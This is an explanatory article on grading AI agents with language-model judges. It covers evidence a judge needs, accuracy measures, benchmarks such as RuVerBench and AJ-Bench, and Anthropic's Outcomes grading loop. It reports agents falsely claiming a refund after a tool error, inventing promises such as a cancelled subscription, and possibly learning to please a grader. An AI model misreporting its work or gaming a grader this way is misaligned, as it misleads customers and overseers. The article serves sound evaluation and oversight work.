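# Using a language model to grade an agent's work: how reliable its verdicts are, and the problem of vague success criteria

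## What does it mean to have a language model grade an agent's work?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools and changing files, databases or websites as it goes. Agents write software, build spreadsheets and answer customers, and the companies that run them need to know how often they get the work right. People can check a few dozen results by hand, but not thousands after every change to the agent, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge, which reads what the agent produced and answers yes or no to a list of statements about it. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers also use the verdicts to compare models, filter training data and supply the reward when they train new models by reinforcement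 learning.

### The parts of a graded task

Suppose a company runs a support agent. A customer complains that the company charged her $42 for an order that never arrived, and the agent must refund the money and write to her. The company grades the agent on two statements:

- A refund of $42 is recorded in the payment system.
- The message is professional.

Each statement is called a criterion. It makes one claim about the work, and the grader answers yes or no. A task's criteria, together with any instructions for checking them, make up its rubric. The grader's answer is called a verdict, and it can cover one criterion or the whole task.

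The agent looks up the order, calls the payment tool, and drafts and sends a message. The transcript, which many papers call the "trajectory", is the full record of what the agent said and did. The final state is what is true in the environment when the agent stops. The two can differ. If the payment tool returned an error and the agent wrote "I have refunded your $42" anyway, the transcript contains a claim of a refund, but the payment system contains no refund. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a similar example in which the agent's last message may say that it has booked a flight, but the test is whether the airline's database holds a reservation.

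The two criteria in the refund example also differ in how likely reviewers are to agree on them. Anyone with access to the payment system can look up the refund, and two people who do so will almost certainly agree. But one reviewer might decide a message isn't "professional" because it opens with "Hi Anna!", while another might pass it for the same friendliness, and the task gives no way to decide which of them is right.

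A company also has to decide how to combine the separate verdicts. Anthropic lists the usual options, which are to require a pass from every grader, to require a weighted total to reach a threshold, or to use some mixture of these. If every criterion must pass, a single mistaken "no" on "professional" fails the task even if the customer got her money back.

### Code, people and models as graders

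"Grader" is a broader term than "judge" and also covers program code and people. For the refund, a short script is enough. It checks whether the payment system shows a $42 refund on the customer's account. Such code is fast and cheap to run, and it gives the same answer every time. But it rejects good work that its author did not foresee. For example, a script that looks for one payment of $42 would fail an agent that returned the money as two payments of $21.

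This happens in real tests too. CORE-Bench is a benchmark in which agents try to reproduce published scientific results, and its grading code marked "96.12" as wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95% after faults in the grading and elsewhere were corrected and the agent was given a less restrictive setup. Anthropic does not break down the gain, so we don't know how much of it came from fixing the number matching.

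Human judgment is the usual standard for anything that code cannot check. An experienced support manager can read the message to the customer and judge whether it is professional. But experts' time is expensive and slow to arrange. According to You and colleagues, human graders also disagree with one another, which limits how consistent their verdicts can be.

A language model falls between the two. It can apply a criterion written in ordinary English to a message that nobody anticipated, thousands of times a day. But it costs more than code, its verdict on the same message can change from one run to the next, and somebody has to compare its verdicts with people's before trusting them.

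People use a model to grade open-ended work mainly because nobody can list every acceptable result in advance. A professional message about a refund, for example, can be written in countless ways. Older automatic measures, such as BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, score a text by how many words and phrases it shares with a reference text, so a good message in different words gets a poor score. A model has no such advantage when the right result is easy to specify. Anthropic therefore recommends grading with code wherever that works, with a model where it doesn't, and with people only sparingly, to check the model.

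The same guide describes an invented test that splits the grading between code and a model. In it, an agent handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Code checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. A model judges whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly, and based its answer on the company's policy. In the $42 example, code would likewise check the payment record and a model would judge the message.

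### From chat answers to finished tasks

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of model judges. MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions for chatbots, on subjects from travel writing to mathematics. Six models answered the questions, and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, read pairs of answers and picked the better one. GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, did the same. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time, compared with 81% agreement among the humans themselves. With ties counted, the figures for answers to the first part of each question were 66% and 63%. The result helped model judges gain acceptance.

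MT-Bench supports using a language model to grade agents less strongly than it may appear to, because its labellers chose the better of two answers, and the better answer can still be wrong. A grader checking an agent's refund has to decide whether the job is done, without a second attempt to compare it with.

The evidence also differs. A judge in the MT-Bench style receives a fixed packet, which You and colleagues write as ŷ = J(x, C), where the verdict ŷ depends only on the work x and the supplied context C, such as the question and the rubric. This is usually fine for a chat answer, because the packet contains the whole work. But an agent's work may consist of files, database entries or a changed web page, and the text given to the judge may record these badly or not at all. Some newer judges can therefore inspect the results directly. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for such judges, has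 them interact with the live environment the agent left behind and base the verdict on its final state.

### A grading loop in use: Anthropic's Outcomes

Many companies run judges only in testing. Anthropic also sells a version that works while the agent is still on the task. The feature is called Outcomes, and it belongs to Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's cloud. (The name is a little unfortunate, because Anthropic's engineers also use "outcome" for what is here called the final state. In the product, an outcome is the result that the developer wants.)

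The developer begins by sending a description of the result and a rubric, which the feature requires. In the main example in *Define outcomes*, Anthropic's documentation for the feature, the developer describes a spreadsheet that values the retailer Costco from its projected cash flows. One line of the rubric requires revenue data from the last five fiscal years, and another requires all the figures to be in a single file with clearly labelled sheets. The agent starts work as soon as the request arrives.

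Once the agent has a version to show, the system starts a grader in a separate context window. A context window is the text a model has available when it produces its output. The agent's window contains its plans, failed attempts and reasons for each decision. The grader does not see that history, so that the agent's choices along the way do not influence the verdict.

The grader then scores each criterion separately and returns an explanation of which ones passed and which failed. What follows depends on the result:

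- If the work meets the rubric, the result is "satisfied" and the loop ends.
- If it does not, the result is "needs revision". The explanation goes back to the agent, which tries again.
- If the agent reaches the cap on rounds, the loop ends without a pass. The cap is three by default, and the developer can raise it to twenty at most.
- If the rubric does not fit the work at all, for example because it contradicts the description, the result is "failed".

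The developer can also interrupt the loop at any point. While the grader runs, the developer sees only that it is running. Its reasoning stays hidden, so the developer has to rely on the explanation it gives at the end.

Suppose the message to the customer goes through this loop. The agent's first draft reads "Refund done, cheers." The grader answers no to "professional" and explains that the message is curt and does not apologise. The agent adds an apology, the grader answers yes, and the loop ends at "satisfied". This result shows only that the grader answered yes, and the grader can be wrong in two ways. A false pass is a yes on work that does not meet the criterion, and here it ends the loop with the fault uncorrected. A false fail is a no on work that meets the criterion, and it sends a good message back to be rewritten, perhaps until the rounds run out.

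A grader can check an agent's sources as well as read its work. In *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a worked example published by Anthropic, one agent writes a research brief with citations, and the grader opens every link and checks every quotation. Nowicki and Bhat chose this task because agents are good at producing documents that look finished, and readers can easily mistake tidy footnotes for sound ones.

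Anthropic reports that the loop improves the work, but the only figures come from its own tests. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the Outcomes public beta in May, reports that task success rose by up to 10 points over a standard prompting loop, with increases of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. Anthropic did not state how many tasks it ran or how it decided that a file was a success. The second omission matters more, because if a similar model with a similar rubric did the final scoring, part of the gain could come from agents learning to produce work that this kind of grader scores highly. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the loop. In April, when Outcomes was still a research preview, Help Net Security's *Claude Managed Agents bring execution and control to AI agent workflows* (2026) gave the same "up to 10 points"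 for Managed Agents as a whole, from internal tests on generating structured files.

In the service described in Google's *Agent and Model Evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform are now GA*, a model can also write the rubric. It derives pass-or-fail tests for each case from the task, the developer's instructions and the list of available tools. The judge then gives a verdict and a reason for each test. Developers can steer the process with their own guidelines and review the generated tests.

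### How to measure a judge

To find out how often a judge is right, a company has people grade a sample of the same work and compares the two sets of verdicts. A person's or panel's verdict, when used as the standard, is called the human label.

In a hypothetical example, a language model judges 100 outputs against one criterion. According to human labels, 80 outputs meet the criterion and 20 do not. The judge passes 78 of the 80 that meet it and 12 of the 20 that do not.

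| | Judge answers yes | Judge answers no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output meets the criterion | 78 | 2 (false fails) | 80 |
| Output does not meet it | 12 (false passes) | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The judge and the human labels match on 78 + 8 = 86 of the 100 outputs, so the agreement is 86%. That is only six percentage points higher than the agreement for a judge that answers yes to everything without reading it, which would match the human labels on 80 outputs.

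Splitting the figure into two rates is more informative. The true-pass rate, or sensitivity, is the share of work meeting the criterion that the judge passes, which here is 78 of 80, or 97.5%. The true-fail rate, or specificity, is the share of work not meeting the criterion that the judge fails, which here is 8 of 20, or 40%. So this judge almost never rejects good work, but it passes more than half of the bad work. If the criterion is that the customer received the $42 refund, the judge passed 12 cases in which the customer never received it.

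Balanced accuracy is the average of the two rates, here 68.75%, or about 69%. Guessing scores 50%, and so does the judge that always answers yes, because it has a true-pass rate of 100% and a true-fail rate of zero. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend this measure for choosing between judges, and they derive it from what a judge does to an agent's score. The pass rate that a judge reports is

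reported pass rate = (true-pass rate × share of work that meets the criterion) + (false-pass rate × share that does not),

where the false-pass rate is 100% minus the true-fail rate. In the example this gives 0.975 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.90, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time appears to succeed 90% of the time. Suppose the developers then improve the agent until it really does succeed 90% of the time. The judge now reports 93.75%, and a gain of ten points has shrunk to less than four. The factor by which it shrinks, 0.375, equals the true-pass rate plus the true-fail rate minus one. Balanced accuracy carries the same information on a more familiar scale, so a judge with a higher balanced accuracy preserves more of the real difference between two agents.

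It weighs both kinds of error equally, so a company that mostly fears false passes should look at the two rates separately.

The other common measure is Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means agreement at the level of chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, the judge answers yes 90% of the time and the human labels are yes 80% of the time. If the two were independent, both would be yes in 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of cases and both would be no in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, so chance agreement is 74%. Observed agreement is 86%, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.46. For the judge that always answers yes, observed and chance agreement are both 80%, so kappa is 0.

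Kappa can make a judge look much worse than raw agreement does. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on the human votes from MT-Bench and found agreement of 79% to 85% but kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance probably explains only part of this gap, because they put chance agreement at about one third, which would give a kappa close to 0.8 for 85% agreement. They also left ties out when they computed agreement but seem to have kept them in for kappa.

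Collot and colleagues have a different objection to kappa, which is that it changes with the mix of good and bad work in the sample even when the judge stays the same. If 99% of outputs met the criterion, the judge in the example would agree with the human labels about 97% of the time and its balanced accuracy would still be about 69%, but its kappa would fall to 0.19. They also argue that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the truth is known, since only how often the judge finds it matters then. That argument works well for the refund, where the truth can be checked in the payment system, but it is harder to apply to "professional", where the human label is one more reader's opinion of the message.

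## What must a judge see to tell whether a task is complete?

A judge can only tell whether an agent issued a refund if its evidence shows whether the money moved. If the agent says it issued the refund after the payment tool returned an error, a judge that sees only the agent's message will probably mark the task complete. A stronger judge model would not help much, because the message contains no sign of the error.

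Developers can give a judge four main kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | In the refund example | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final message | "I have refunded your $42" | Rude or confusing wording, an unanswered question | A refund that never happened |
| Output files | A refund receipt that the agent wrote | A missing file, a wrong name or amount in it | Whether the payment system matches the receipt |
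| Full transcript | The payment tool's error, followed by the message | Ignored errors, skipped checks, wrong tool calls | Changes that no tool result or screenshot captured |
| Final state, inspected with tools | A payment record with no refund | A missing, wrong or duplicate refund | A skipped check that happened to do no harm |

The best evidence to show the judge depends on the criterion. To assess whether "the message is professional", the judge needs the message and perhaps the complaint it answers, but not the payment record.

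Output files are strong evidence when the file is the result the user wanted. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent that had to create a note with a given filename and text. The screenshots showed both in the editor, so the judges passed the work. But the agent had never saved the note, and checking the phone's storage would have shown that the file did not exist. A receipt for the $42 is weaker evidence, because the agent can write a receipt without paying anyone.

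### Judging from the final message alone

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) measured how much a judge misses when it receives only the customer's request and the agent's reply. The test uses a simulated support desk with seven tools and a written procedure. The agent must verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check that the order is eligible, and then either refund the authorised amount or escalate the case. Its reply may claim only what the records support.

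A fixed script plays the agent and follows the procedure perfectly. A second program takes one of these correct runs, changes a single step and replays the run. Because the faults are introduced deliberately, every run has an exact label and nobody has to grade it by hand. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, with 50 runs for each of six faults.

Four of the faults leave the reply the same as in the clean run. In these, the agent looks up the order again instead of reading the policy, requests the policy for a product that doesn't exist, sends a refund without checking eligibility, or refunds an unauthorised amount. The other two change the reply, because the agent either stops early and sends a holding message or adds an invented promise.

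The judge was Qwen2.5 14B, a fairly small open model. When it saw only the request and the reply, it flagged 34% to 76% of the faults that left the reply unchanged, depending on the type of fault. The text it received for each faulty run was identical to the text for the matching clean run, and it flagged the clean runs just as often, so it had not detected any of these faults. Without the clean runs for comparison, the percentages would have suggested a mediocre but useful judge.

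Mohammadi's measure for exposing this is called paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of the matching clean runs flagged.

Suppose a judge flags 15 of 20 refunds that the agent sent without an eligibility check. If it also flags 15 of the 20 matching correct refunds, its paired discrimination is 0.75 − 0.75 = 0. A judge that flags all the faulty refunds and none of the correct ones scores 1.

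This equals the true-pass rate plus the true-fail rate minus one, which is also the factor by which a judge shrinks the measured difference between two agents. The matching makes it more informative here. Mohammadi's reply-only judge flagged 13 of the 17 clean runs with a full-price refund (76%), but none of 50 clean runs in which the agent correctly escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer order. A fault that can only occur where a refund is due therefore gets a high flag rate whether or not the judge notices it. The judge flagged 33% of all 100 clean runs, so comparing 76% with that average would overstate its skill by 43 points.

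The same model did much better when it was given every step and told to check each one. It flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs, so its paired discrimination was 1 on those four types of fault. With only 100 clean runs, though, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of a company's real cases were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be correct.

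The instruction given to the judge mattered as well as the evidence it saw. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it only about the reply, its paired discrimination on the same faults was 0.69.

These results are strong evidence against grading a process from the reply alone, but much weaker evidence that reading the steps solves the problem. The reply-only judge's paired discrimination would be zero with any model, because the two replies in each pair are identical. The step-reading judge's perfect score comes from one author's simulation, with one model and one artificial fault per run. Under the same step-checking instruction, a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it was useless as a judge. In an October rerun on newer software, the reply-only judge's flag rates on the unchanged replies fell to between 20% and 26%, but its paired discrimination was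 still zero.

Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B act as the agent in 60 cases. Automatic checks found 13 failures, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge caught only 6 of the 13 and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 47 runs. The reply-only judge caught 11 but wrongly flagged 18. Balanced accuracy was about 69% for the step-checking judge and 73% for the reply-only judge, so seeing the steps no longer gave an advantage. The sample is tiny and the checks cannot detect two of the six fault types, but the comparison shows how much that advantage depends on which mistakes an agent actually makes.

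### Reading the full transcript

A transcript gives the judge many more places to look for an error. KC (2026), in *BabelJudge*, lists nine ways to damage a correct transcript for testing judges:

- change a value passed to a tool, such as $24 for $42
- swap one tool for another
- insert a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- leave out a required value
- add a meaningless one
- remove an intermediate step
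- alter the result that a tool returned
- cut the run off halfway
- pad it with repeated steps.

Padding a transcript tests whether a judge prefers it just because it is longer. KC proposes measures for these errors but doesn't report how any judge performs on them, so the list is mainly useful as a checklist for building tests.

Transcripts from agents that use websites are harder to read, because much of the evidence is in screenshots. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, argue that earlier judges received either too little or too much. Some saw only the last screenshot and lost the intermediate steps, while others received every screenshot and ran into the limit on how much text and imagery a model can take in. Their own method, WebJudge, has three steps:

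1. The model lists the key requirements of the task. For a restaurant search, these might be the location and the minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, scores its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps those that reach a threshold.
3. It decides whether the agent succeeded, using the task, the requirements, the selected screenshots and the list of actions.

Xue and colleagues tested WebJudge on six agents and 300 tasks on live websites. It agreed with human labels about 85% of the time, and its estimates of the agents' success rates were off by 3.8 percentage points on average.

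*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) reported less encouraging figures in the same month. It compared 12 judges with expert labels on 1,302 transcripts from five sets of web tasks, focusing on precision, the share of a judge's passes that are correct. The best judge, built on GPT-4o, reached 69.8%, so about three in ten of its passes were false. The tasks' official graders, which follow hand-written rules, had a precision of 83.8% but recognised only 55.9% of the successful runs.

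WebJudge's basic approach is still in use. *StructAgent* (2026) applied it with Qwen3.5-27B, a newer open model, and checked the judge against human labels on 150 runs. The judge agreed with the labels on 129 runs (86%), roughly the same rate as the method achieved in 2025. The disagreements were 7 false passes and 14 false fails.

Wang, Gu and colleagues tested newer judges on the work of phone agents. Their benchmark, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 transcripts from 68 Android apps, which nine graduate students labelled as successes or failures. The researchers combined six judging methods with five models into 30 judges, whose accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. One method was the design that Lù and colleagues had used on websites, and its precision with the newer models was between 80% and 91%. Better models probably explain part of the improvement over the earlier 69.8%, but the tasks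 are different, and precision also rises when a larger share of the attempts succeed.

Elaborate methods did not reliably beat a simple one. With three of the five models, the most accurate judge received only the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. A method that relied on the last screen was among the weakest, at 76% to 84%. For example, when one agent created a folder as instructed and then moved to another screen, judges that relied on the last screenshot marked the task as failed.

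Whether the errors are mostly false passes or false fails also depends on the model. Wang, Gu and colleagues looked at transcripts that at least four of five methods got wrong. With GPT-5 mini, 30 of the 48 such transcripts were false fails. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of the 78 were false passes, often in cases where the agent had finished only part of the task or ignored a condition. For instance, judges accepted any car park when the task was to find the nearest one.

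### How judge errors reorder a ranking

A judge that was better than guessing and had the same true-pass and true-fail rates for every agent would still rank the agents correctly. The ranking changes when the judge's error rates are higher for some agents than for others.

To measure this, Wang, Gu and colleagues ranked 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, once with the human labels and once with each judge. They compared each judge's ranking with the human one using a rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The most accurate judge scored 0.97, and the lowest score was 0.69. They also report that differences between judges can move an agent by up to 13 positions, but they don't break that figure down. The list mixes four agent models with six sets of tasks, so the figure doesn't mean that a model would fall 13 places on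 an ordinary leaderboard.

High precision alone did not produce a good ranking. The judge with the 0.69 correlation had higher precision than the most accurate judge (91.1% against 87.6%), but it passed only 66.9% of the successful runs, while the most accurate judge passed 96.3%. Across all 30 judges, ranking quality was closely correlated with balanced accuracy (0.87) and unrelated to precision.

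Judge errors also affected agents during training. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained a phone agent with rewards from different graders and then tested it with a rule-based checker. The agent succeeded on 54.6% of the easier tasks when the same checker had supplied the rewards, 45.4% with the best language-model judge, and 39.9% with the weakest. The checker had an advantage because it both trained and tested the agent, but among the three judges, the more accurate ones broadly produced more successful agents.

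### Judging progress step by step

A verdict on the whole task doesn't show how far a failed agent got. If the support agent finds the right order and confirms that it qualifies but cannot issue the refund, it gets the same failing verdict as an agent that never found the order.

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) breaks computer tasks into subgoals. Its 305 Linux desktop tasks contain 2,814 subgoals, about nine per task, with later subgoals depending on earlier ones. For every step in a transcript, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. This produced 67,264 labels. A judge then had to reproduce them from the whole transcript.

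The table compares the best judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting, with an independent human reviewer. The scores are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the yes and no answers, and a perfect score is 100.

| Question about each step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
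| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The score for completion slightly overstates the judge's accuracy, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues counted each answer only where the judge had answered the preceding questions correctly. But the judge also did well on the simpler question of whether the agent had completed a subgoal by the end of the run. It was right for 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for the human reviewer.

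Whether a subgoal is possible and whether the agent is making progress are harder to judge from the record. A menu option may seem not to exist until somebody opens the right submenu, and a change to a program can add both a feature and a bug. Human reviewers also agreed less on these two questions than on the others. More reasoning did not fix the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol called 9.7% of subgoals impossible with reasoning switched off and 5.1% at the highest setting, while human reviewers called 15.3% impossible.

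These results cover only one family of models. A single transcript could contain hundreds of screenshots, and the researchers tried Claude, Gemini and open models but could not get them to accept such large requests.

### Letting the judge inspect the final state

A judge with tools can look up the missing refund instead of inferring it from the transcript. *AJ-Bench* tests how much this helps, using 155 tasks and 516 labelled transcripts. The tasks cover web research, files and databases, and office documents. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replay the agent's actions to rebuild the environment as the agent left it. The judge can open files, query the database or examine the screen before giving its verdict.

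Two models took the test both with and without tools, and tools raised each model's F1 score by about 13 points. F1 combines precision and the true-pass rate into one number, here out of 100. GPT-5 mini, at its low reasoning setting, rose from 59.0 to 72.4, and DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 64.5 to 77.3.

Tools did not fully make up for a weaker model, though. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 75 by reading alone, beating GPT-5 mini with tools at the low setting and nearly matching its 76.0 with tools at the medium setting. *AJ-Bench* therefore goes too far in claiming that judges with tools consistently beat the best reading-only judges.

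The gains also varied by task. GPT-5 mini improved by 31 points on presentations but by less than two on databases, where its score rose from 65.5 to 67.3. The database transcripts are split fairly evenly between successes and failures, and a judge that passed every transcript in an evenly split set would have an F1 of about 67. Even with direct access to the database, then, GPT-5 mini did little better than a judge that passed everything. A judge with tools still has to choose the right query and understand the result. Allowing DeepSeek-V3.2 more rounds of tool use improved its scores in the areas tested, but turning on its extra reasoning did not improve its overall score.

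The researchers left out office tasks with subjective elements and web tasks whose answers change quickly, such as prices. Their figures therefore apply to judges working on fairly clear questions in a stable environment.

Even a perfect inspection of the final state would miss some failures. In 175 of Mohammadi's 300 faulty runs, the case still ended with the correct refund or escalation. An agent that refunds a full-price order without checking eligibility leaves the same payment record as one that checked first. If the company requires the check, the judge also needs the transcript to see whether the agent did it.

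### When more evidence makes a judge worse

A judge given the whole of a long transcript can miss the one line that matters. In the refund example, the payment error may be a single tool result among dozens of searches and policy pages.

Wang, Gu and colleagues measured a version of this trade-off by keeping the cost of the images roughly constant. A judge built on GPT-5 mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 screenshots at a quarter of full resolution, and 86.6% accurate with 192 screenshots at one sixty-fourth. The larger set covered more moments in the run, but each image was harder to read.

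Adding a different type of evidence can also make a judge's verdicts worse. Lù and colleagues gave a judge built on GPT-4o mini a screenshot of the final page, and its precision was 64.5%. When they added a text description of the page's structure, precision fell to 62.1%, although the judge recognised slightly more of the successful runs. In the office tasks in *AJ-Bench*, screenshots and page structure together worked best for spreadsheets, but screenshots alone worked best for text documents.

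The agent's own account is especially risky to show a judge because it can present a failure as a success. Xue and colleagues left the agent's final response out of WebJudge partly because it often contained false claims that made the verdicts worse. Anthropic's Outcomes feature also keeps the agent's history from the grader. But when Wang, Gu and colleagues added the agent's reasoning to three screenshots, the judge's accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.8% with GPT-5 mini and did not change with Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

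The judge also needs to see the agent's message when the message is part of the work. In one of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the agent handled the refund correctly and then told the customer that it had also cancelled her subscription, though no subscription appears in the records. The step-checking judge went through all six steps, found that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. It caught one type of invented promise, an apology with a voucher, all 8 times, but caught the other three types in only 1 of 42 runs. In 11 of its misses, it mentioned the invented sentence and accepted it. A separate check that looks for each claim in the records might catch these promises, but Mohammadi did not test one.

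## How often are yes-or-no verdicts right when the criterion is clear?

A judge can have all the evidence it needs and still give the wrong verdict on a criterion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens, using a benchmark called RuVerBench. In each of its 2,458 test cases, the judge decides whether an agent's output meets one criterion. The output is a research report in 1,615 cases, averaging about 7,100 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), and a coding agent's transcript in the other 843, averaging about 49,400 tokens.

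Hired annotators and an internal group separately labelled every pair. They agreed on 90.4% of the pairs (a kappa of 0.81), and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours.

The results apply to the favourable case, because Peng and colleagues first removed criteria that were ambiguous, subjective or impossible to check. They would have removed "The message is professional", for example.

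They tested 18 models. The table gives the balanced accuracy of six of them, averaged over four categories of criterion.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K2.6, the best open model | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, an older small model | 51.6% | 61.7% |
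| Human reference | 94.5% | 90.5% |

On research reports the best judge matches the human reference, and on coding transcripts it trails by about a point. But the comparison favors the humans, because their own labels became the standard wherever the two groups agreed. If both groups made the same mistake, they are marked correct and a judge that got the answer right is marked wrong. The human figure for coding is also an average of 94.8% for the hired annotators and 86.2% for the internal group, and GPT-5.4 scored between the two.

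Small differences between judges on the coding transcripts don't mean much either, because only 145 of the 843 pairs are labeled "not satisfied". If these are spread evenly over the categories, the tool-use category has about 16, and one changed verdict there moves a judge's overall score by 0.8 points.

In the coding transcripts, criteria about tool use and project rules were the hardest to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, scored 87.8% on planning criteria but 72.1% on tool use. A criterion such as "the agent never issued a refund before checking eligibility" is clear, but the judge has to find every refund in the transcript and look at what came before it.

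### Partial satisfaction and added requirements

Peng and colleagues read the leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main patterns. In one, the judge answers yes when the agent has only partly met the criterion. For example, a criterion required a coding agent to merge similar tests into a single test that runs on several inputs. GPT-5.4 identified some tests that the agent had merged this way and answered yes, although other repetitive tests remained.

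At other times a judge adds a requirement that the criterion does not state. One research report described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. The human label was "satisfied", but Claude Opus 4.7 answered no because the report did not explicitly call the filters a necessary mitigation measure.

Both mistakes could easily occur in the refund example. Suppose the criterion is "the message states the amount and the date on which the money will arrive". A judge might pass "We have refunded your $42", even though the message gives no date. It might also fail "We have refunded your $42, and it will arrive on Friday" because there is no apology, which the criterion doesn't require.

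A judge can also apply a different standard from the one in the criterion. One criterion required the agent to write to the user in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed a transcript in which the agent wrote in English, because the user had written in English.

None of these judges is easy to label as strict or lenient overall. GPT-5.4 was strict on coding transcripts, where it often treated optional steps as required, but more permissive on research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 was more permissive on coding and strict about the facts and formatting of reports.

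The three leading judges (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7) also made mostly different mistakes. On average, their errors overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding transcripts. Peng and colleagues conclude that the errors come more from the individual models than from the difficulty of the criteria.

The judges' errors are not independent. If two judges each got 8% of the reports wrong at random, their errors would overlap by only about 4% to 8%, depending on how the overlap is calculated. The observed overlap is 16.1%, at least twice that, so some pairs are hard for all three judges. A second judge from another company would catch many of the first one's mistakes, but fewer than if their errors were independent.

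### Strict prompts, several criteria per call and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also tested three common changes to how a judge works, using six models and a fifth of the benchmark. This subset has only about 170 coding pairs, and perhaps 30 of them fail their criterion, so one verdict can move a coding score by three points or more.

The strict prompt allowed a yes only when the output met the criterion explicitly and completely. On coding transcripts, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. On research reports, the changes were smaller, from −4.0 to +1.0 points. Peng and colleagues attribute the large swings to weaker models being more sensitive to wording. The strict prompt may also have helped judges that were too lenient and hurt those that were already strict, because it prevents false passes but causes false fails.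 A prompt that accepted equivalent wording lowered the coding scores of five of the six models.

Giving the judge several criteria per call saves money because it reads the transcript only once. On research reports, four criteria per call changed the scores by less than two points. On coding transcripts, five criteria per call lowered Kimi K2.6's score by 19.7 points and GLM-5.1's by 35.4 points, which would bring GLM-5.1 down to about the level of guessing. Divided attention over a long transcript is a plausible cause. Peng and colleagues also replaced answers that their software could not read with random verdicts, so formatting failures may account for some of the drop.

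A judge that can reopen the evidence seems to do much better when grading many criteria in one session. In *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested Gandalf, a judge they built. It runs in the agent's own environment and chooses which files to open for each criterion. Its F1 score (maximum 1) was 0.870 with four criteria per session, 0.880 with sixteen and 0.858 with sixty-four. Grading the whole dataset cost about $72 with four criteria per session and $10 with sixty-four.

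The saving matters. Dücker and colleagues tested a different method, in which GPT-5.4 reread the full transcript for every criterion, but they stopped the test after a single task cost $189.

**Repeated votes.** A judge's verdict can change from one run to the next, so developers sometimes run it several times and take the majority verdict. Three votes raised the six models' coding scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes. On research reports, no model gained more than about one point.

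Voting helps only when the judge is more likely to be right than wrong on the particular question. If the chance of a correct verdict on one run is p, and the runs are independent, then

chance that a majority of three is correct = p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

Majority voting reduces random errors but makes a consistent error more likely. If the judge detects a missing refund 80% of the time, three votes raise this to 90% and nine raise it to 98%. But if the judge tends to accept the agent's message as true and detects the missing refund only 30% of the time, three votes lower this to 22% and nine lower it to 10%.

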